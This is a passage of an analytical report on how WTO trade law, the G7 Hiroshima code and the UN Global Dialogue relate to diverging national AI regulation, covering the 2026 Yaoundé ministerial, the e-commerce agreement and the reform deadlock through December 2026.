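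Adjudicators have tended to accept a government's aim readily and scrutinise its means more strictly. In a dispute over Brazilian tax measures, they accepted that bridging the digital divide was a reasonably important objective and that Brazil had designed its programme to protect public morals. Brazil still lost on this point because it had not shown that the offending parts of the programme were necessary. Similarly, a government defending an AI rule would probably find it easy to name a legitimate aim, but it would have to explain why it needed to burden foreign suppliers in that particular way.

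The national security exception is much wider. GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV bis allow a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A panel decided in 2019 that it could review whether those circumstances existed. The United States rejects that view. When China complained in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the US replied that the WTO could not settle questions of national security.

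On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode. If the Malaysian company had built its X-ray service on one of those models, it would have had to switch models or stop. Malaysia would have had little to rely on at the WTO, because the US would almost certainly have cited national security, and the market-opening duties in GATS protect foreign suppliers entering a market, not foreign customers who lose access to a supplier.

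Even a government with a good case may not get a binding result. Members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. The Appellate Body still cannot hear appeals because the US has blocked appointments to it, so the losing side can keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the US has not joined them. The blockage makes the TBT Committee more important as a place to settle disagreements, but it also weakens the Committee, since a government that ignores a complaint there has less reason to fear a formal dispute.

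### Source code and oversight

Some critics fear that trade rules could restrict governments' oversight of AI. Several trade agreements outside the WTO, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbid governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition for selling its software. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from forcing companies to hand over technology, but a health regulator investigating why the X-ray tool misses tumours in some patients may have good reason to look at the code.

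Defenders of these bans point to their exceptions. The North American agreement allows regulators and courts to demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This should cover an inquiry into a faulty scanner, but it is less clear whether it covers routine checks of every AI tool before sale, or sharing the code with outside researchers, so the critics have a point about the wording. But source code reveals only part of how a modern AI system behaves, because much depends on numerical parameters learned from data. A regulator would often learn more by testing the tool on new images, which a ban on demanding source code does not prevent.

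Within the WTO, the conflict is mostly hypothetical for now. Its agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to protect software through copyright (Article 10) and to protect trade secrets (Article 39), but neither article prevents a regulator from inspecting code in confidence. The members negotiating the e-commerce agreement left source code provisions out of their July 2024 text after the US withdrew its support for them. If the Malaysian company sells its tool in the EU, it may therefore have to show regulators its code when other checks have failed, and Malaysia could not invoke a WTO rule that specifically bans such demands.

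## The UN, the G7 and the WTO's own deadlock, 2023 to December 2026

The WTO is one of several places where governments discuss AI. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Neither the code nor the Dialogue requires governments to change their laws. The WTO's agreements do bind governments, but only on trade, and its members have struggled to agree on anything new.

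| | Who takes part | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven countries and the EU | How developers of advanced AI should manage its risks | Voluntary code for companies |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | AI governance in general, including safety, human rights and development | None |
| WTO | 166 members, including China and, as a separate customs territory, Taiwan | Trade, including trade in goods and services that use AI | Binding agreements, with the appeal stage blocked |

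Taiwan is a member of the WTO but not of the UN. Its WTO membership matters for AI because the world depends heavily on its semiconductor factories. Okonjo-Iweala listed this dependence among the weak points of world trade when she spoke to CSIS in April 2026.

### A voluntary code for developers

The G7 started the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023 and published guiding principles and the code of conduct that October. Companies that follow the code assess and reduce the risks of their AI systems and disclose how they do it. Since 2025 they have been able to report this through the OECD's common framework.

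Okonjo-Iweala does not seem to have commented publicly on the Hiroshima Process, so a comparison has to start from the call for global coordination in the WTO Secretariat's 2024 report, as summarised in The Star's *WTO report examines AI's impact on global trade* (2024). The G7 also wants a common approach, but its code covers how developers should behave, while the Secretariat was worried about what governments demand of foreign sellers. A developer could follow the whole code and still need a separate certificate in every country. The G7 also excludes China, whose participation Okonjo-Iweala called for in Paris in 2025.

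The code could still help if governments used it to compare their own rules. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, described one such attempt in the UN Dialogue's session on interoperability, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. He said Japan was working with Singapore and other members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, to match the Hiroshima framework with ASEAN's own. They had found many more similarities than gaps, and differences in society or culture explained most of the gaps.

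This is encouraging, though general guidance is easier to match than detailed law. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, a large Indian technology company, told the same session that his firm had tried to build an AI model to map different rules onto one another and found it harder than expected. In an ISO standard, he said, "transparency" means that a model must be explainable, but under the EU's AI Act it means that the company must have evidence such as system logs. A company that meets one requirement may therefore have more work to do to meet the other, even with a shared glossary. Most small exporters can't afford to pay people to sort this out, as Infosys can.

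### The UN Dialogue and the warning against uniformity

The UN's work began with the Global Digital Compact, which its members adopted in September 2024. In 2025, a General Assembly resolution set up the Dialogue and a scientific panel. The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, according to the UN (2026). It reports on the evidence every year, and governments and others then discuss AI governance at the Dialogue. The Dialogue's mandate, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, particularly to close digital divides, and it does not extend to negotiating rules.

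The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called it the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to AI governance.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science, innovation, technology and telecommunications, opened the session on interoperability by warning that it "must not mean regulatory uniformity". The UN's *Co-chairs’ letter* (2026) names her as one of the session's two leaders. She was formerly Costa Rica's vice minister of foreign trade, according to her OECD profile, *Paula Bogantes Zamora*.

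Her reason was that countries start from very different positions. She said 5G networks reached 70 per cent of people in Asia-Pacific in 2025 but only 12 per cent in Africa. Many countries would struggle to apply an AI rulebook that assumes fast connections, computing power and specialist regulators, so common rules could deepen inequality. But she was equally critical of governments that use national circumstances as an excuse not to recognise each other's safeguards. She proposed that governments agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation and compatible ways of reporting incidents before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and that mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates come later.

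This is very close to what Okonjo-Iweala wants, and more specific than anything in her two forewords. It also adds to the difficulty with international standards under the TBT Agreement, because a standard that assumes a well-equipped laboratory may not suit a country without one.

Leonardo Cervera Navas, who spoke at the session for the EU's data protection supervisor, was less wary of common rules. He pointed out that flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York, and he wanted some basic safety and ethical rules for AI to apply everywhere. The comparison works better for physical safety than for matters on which values differ, such as facial recognition.

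Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, came closest to Okonjo-Iweala's economic argument. He shared her concern about compliance costs for small firms, and added that weaker states may have to copy a dominant framework or risk losing trade and investment. But the first problem he listed was that developers may move to countries with weak oversight. Trade law does little about that, because the WTO agreements mainly limit how governments regulate and seldom require them to regulate.

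No one from the WTO spoke on the session's first panel, which had speakers from Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the EU, Infosys and the UN's scientific panel. The recurring themes CADE identifies in the co-chairs' summary include AI divides, human rights and the protection of children, but not trade.

### What the US rejection leaves possible

The US delegation said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the successor to the Paris summit, that the United States opposes global governance of AI. WTO Deputy Director-General Johanna Hill spoke there about spreading AI through trade. She repeated the projection that trade could grow by nearly 40 per cent by 2040 and said that countries needed infrastructure and skills to benefit, as ANI (2026) reported. Hill urged them to invest "now and not waiting". Governments that disagree about regulation can easily accept this message, since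 it concerns buying, selling and using AI rather than regulating it jointly.

The US position rules out any AI agreement among all WTO members, because the US could block consensus. The trade committees can still work, because a government can raise a concern about another member's draft law without anyone's permission. The US has an interest in doing so, since its companies sell AI in most of the world. Such a discussion is limited to one country's measure and its effect on trade, and creates no global authority over AI.

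WTO committees already do some of this. The WTO said in September 2025 that 80 of the specific trade concerns raised in its committees had focused on AI. The Secretariat must have counted broadly, because by late 2024 it had found only five about AI-related technologies in the TBT Committee. Even so, the number suggests that AI comes up in trade disputes that few people would describe as AI governance.

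Another example is the committee for the Information Technology Agreement, whose participants charge no tariffs on a list of technology products. On 23 June 2026 it held a symposium on AI that China and Thailand proposed. Jiao (2026), in *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展*, reported for Xinhua that China's ambassador suggested studying whether to add new AI-enabled products to the list. The ambassador also complained about unilateral export controls, presumably with the US in mind. Thailand's ambassador wanted more discussion of data governance, intellectual property and international standards.

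Tariffs on hardware are a sensible subject for the WTO. Okonjo-Iweala told CSIS that world goods trade grew by 4.6 per cent in 2025, and that AI goods accounted for 42 per cent of the growth. Trade in AI goods boomed while countries' AI laws were diverging, but this is weak evidence against her warning because the goods are largely things like chips and servers, which those laws hardly touch. The figure is little guide to trade in AI software and services, where diverging laws would do the most harm.

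### Yaoundé, March 2026

The WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference opened in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 26 March 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that Okonjo-Iweala told ministers the old world order and multilateral system had "irrevocably changed" and would not come back. The WTO (2026) listed separate ministerial sessions on subjects including reform, e-commerce, agriculture and fisheries, but none on AI.

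The main decision before them was on the e-commerce moratorium. Members first pledged in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they had renewed the pledge repeatedly. The US and several others wanted to make it permanent, while some members wanted to end it. Okonjo-Iweala told CSIS that the US and others then changed their positions, and 164 of the 166 members reached terms they could all accept. She extended the conference by about 12 hours, until midnight on Sunday, but the last two members, which she did not name, did not agree. Brazil had objected publicly. Its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, accused members of defending duty-free digital trade while keeping farm tariffs as high as possible, according to Africanews' *WTO chief praises hard work despite lack of deal at Yaounde talks* (2026).

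The reform plan, which was meant to make WTO decisions easier, failed along with the customs moratorium. Ambassadors had spent nine months preparing the plan, and ministers had worked out a programme with progress reports every six months and a ministerial review after a year. Okonjo-Iweala said the US felt that if the moratorium did not go through, the reform plan should not either. WTO members can link unrelated decisions in this way, so two objections to the moratorium also held up the reform plan.

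The moratorium affects AI firms, but it has little to do with diverging AI rules. It stops a government from charging customs duties on an AI translation sent from a server abroad, but not from demanding an audit of the translation software. Its expiry did not impose any duties, but left governments free, as far as this pledge was concerned, to introduce them.

Okonjo-Iweala was disappointed but fairly positive when she spoke to CSIS in April. She had called Yaoundé a "turning point", and she thought it had moved the WTO in the right direction because ministers had drawn up a plan to reform the organisation, though they had not formally adopted it. She gave the US credit for adjusting its position on the moratorium. Talks would continue in Geneva.

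Others were much harsher. CSIS's *World Trade Organization Ministerial Post-Mortem* said ministers had failed to meet even low expectations. It found that the conference had achieved none of the ambitions of two years earlier, which included reform, a completed fisheries agreement, progress on agriculture and a longer moratorium. Peter Ungphakorn, a former WTO spokesman, told the news agency AFP that the US had arrived with hard red lines and apparently had not tried to compromise, Africanews reported. Participants who spoke to the Third World Network also blamed American negotiating strategy for much of the failure.

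The two accounts of the US position may describe different moments, since a delegation can arrive with hard demands and soften them on the last night. Okonjo-Iweala saw the final negotiations, but she also needs American cooperation and has reason to be polite. Her critics are right that members adopted nothing on reform or the moratorium, and her claim that a path exists depends on whether members later take it.

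Cameroon's government, which hosted the conference, added a more mundane explanation in a September paper quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). It wrote that most ministers leave after about two days, before decision-making has begun.

### The e-commerce agreement and smaller groups

Sixty-six members, by Okonjo-Iweala's count, launched interim arrangements at Yaoundé for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, whose text they had negotiated by July 2024. The text has no article on AI, and its practical rules help AI companies mainly in the way they help any company that sells online. It also lacks provisions on data flows and source code, so it does almost nothing about diverging AI rules.

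It matters as a precedent because Okonjo-Iweala sees plurilateral agreements as the "wave of the future". She does not want to abolish consensus, and told CSIS that no member, large or small, wants that. Her model is the EU, which she said had found a practical way to work with consensus. WTO members that want to move ahead could do so in groups, as 129 had done in an agreement to ease investment in developing countries. A group of governments could in principle do the same for AI, for instance by accepting one another's test certificates.

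But even a willing group needs all the other members to agree before its deal can become part of the WTO's rules. Some members have blocked the e-commerce agreement, so its participants (67 by July) decided to apply it among themselves in the meantime. Okonjo-Iweala certified it and agreed to act as its depositary, the official who receives governments' ratifications. Members argued about this at length in the General Council on 14 and 15 July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan had no problem with the content, but objected to the use of the Director-General and the Secretariat for a deal that members had not approved. India feared it would set a precedent, and the US said the agreement was "not a WTO agreement". Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed her to certify the agreement and no WTO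 rule prevented her from doing so, though she urged the participants to settle matters with the other members.

The objectors have a reasonable point, since the Secretariat works for all 166 members. If it can support any deal that some of them make, the right to block a deal loses much of its value. But the participants are not asking anyone else to obey their rules, and a strict reading would push them to cooperate outside the WTO, where other members would be less able to see or join their work. In *WTO reform after Yaoundé*, Spisak (2026) sees such coalitions of the willing as a possible path to future cooperation.

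Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states has nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements, although two-thirds of its members have joined the one on investment. Their caution would make more sense for AI. If rich countries with good laboratories accepted each other's AI tests, exporters elsewhere could be at a greater disadvantage than before, unless the rich countries also accepted tests from other countries or helped those countries to join. Plurilateral agreements, Okonjo-Iweala's preferred way around the deadlock, could then hurt the small exporters she wants to help.

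### September to December 2026

The WTO held its first World Trade and Tech Day in Geneva on 14 September 2026. Okonjo-Iweala was scheduled to give the welcoming address, followed by a ministers' discussion of why AI is a trade policy issue, according to the WTO's *World Trade and Tech Day to explore policies to make AI work*. Panels covered lower trade costs, developing economies, services, intellectual property and standards. eTrade for all's *AI and Trade* (2026) said the event would also discuss the WTO's role in "shaping AI governance". That is more ambitious than Okonjo-Iweala's 2024 foreword, in which she wanted the WTO to join the debate.

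The *World Trade Report 2026* came out the next day and covered the trading system as a whole. The Secretariat's economists compared three possible futures with their baseline for 2050. The figures come from Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10* (2026).

| Scenario | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Members strengthen the multilateral system | +2.9% | +17.9% |
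| Countries cooperate within geopolitical blocs | −5.1% | −18.6% |
| Free trade agreements replace multilateral cooperation | −6.9% | −26.9% |

The gap between the best and worst outcomes is almost 10 per cent of world GDP. The WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, called this the potential cost of failing to reform, if members are right that the present situation cannot last. That condition matters because the baseline has no such loss. The scenarios do not estimate the cost of different AI laws, but they help explain why Okonjo-Iweala wants plurilateral agreements inside the WTO, since the worst outcome is the one in which separate trade deals replace the organization.

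She soon used the report to warn about tariffs. On 22 September, *WTO chief warns Trump tariff war risks 7% global GDP hit* (Motsoeneng, 2026) reported her warning that further erosion of the rules under retaliatory tariffs could cut world trade by 20 per cent. The 7 per cent loss of GDP in the headline matches the free trade agreement scenario, but exports fall by nearly 27 per cent in that scenario, so the 7 and 20 per cent figures do not seem to come from the same scenario.

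The reform talks had resumed but made little progress. Almost 60 delegations spoke about reform at the General Council on 5 and 6 October, and several small delegations complained that there were too many meetings, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). The US again criticised Okonjo-Iweala for acting as depositary, and the EU defended her. The US also wants to change the principle that members treat all their trading partners equally, which is one of a small exporter's main protections against a discriminatory AI rule. The meeting produced no decisions on reform or on the moratorium, which Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described as "currently lapsed".

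Routine work continued in the TBT Committee and elsewhere. But on 30 November Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). She said people wanted results on food security, oceans and livelihoods, jobs, development, services and reform, a list that did not include AI. She asked members to use 2027 to regain momentum before the next ministerial conference, in 2028. The General Council could renew the moratorium before then, but in early December there was no sign that it would do so soon.
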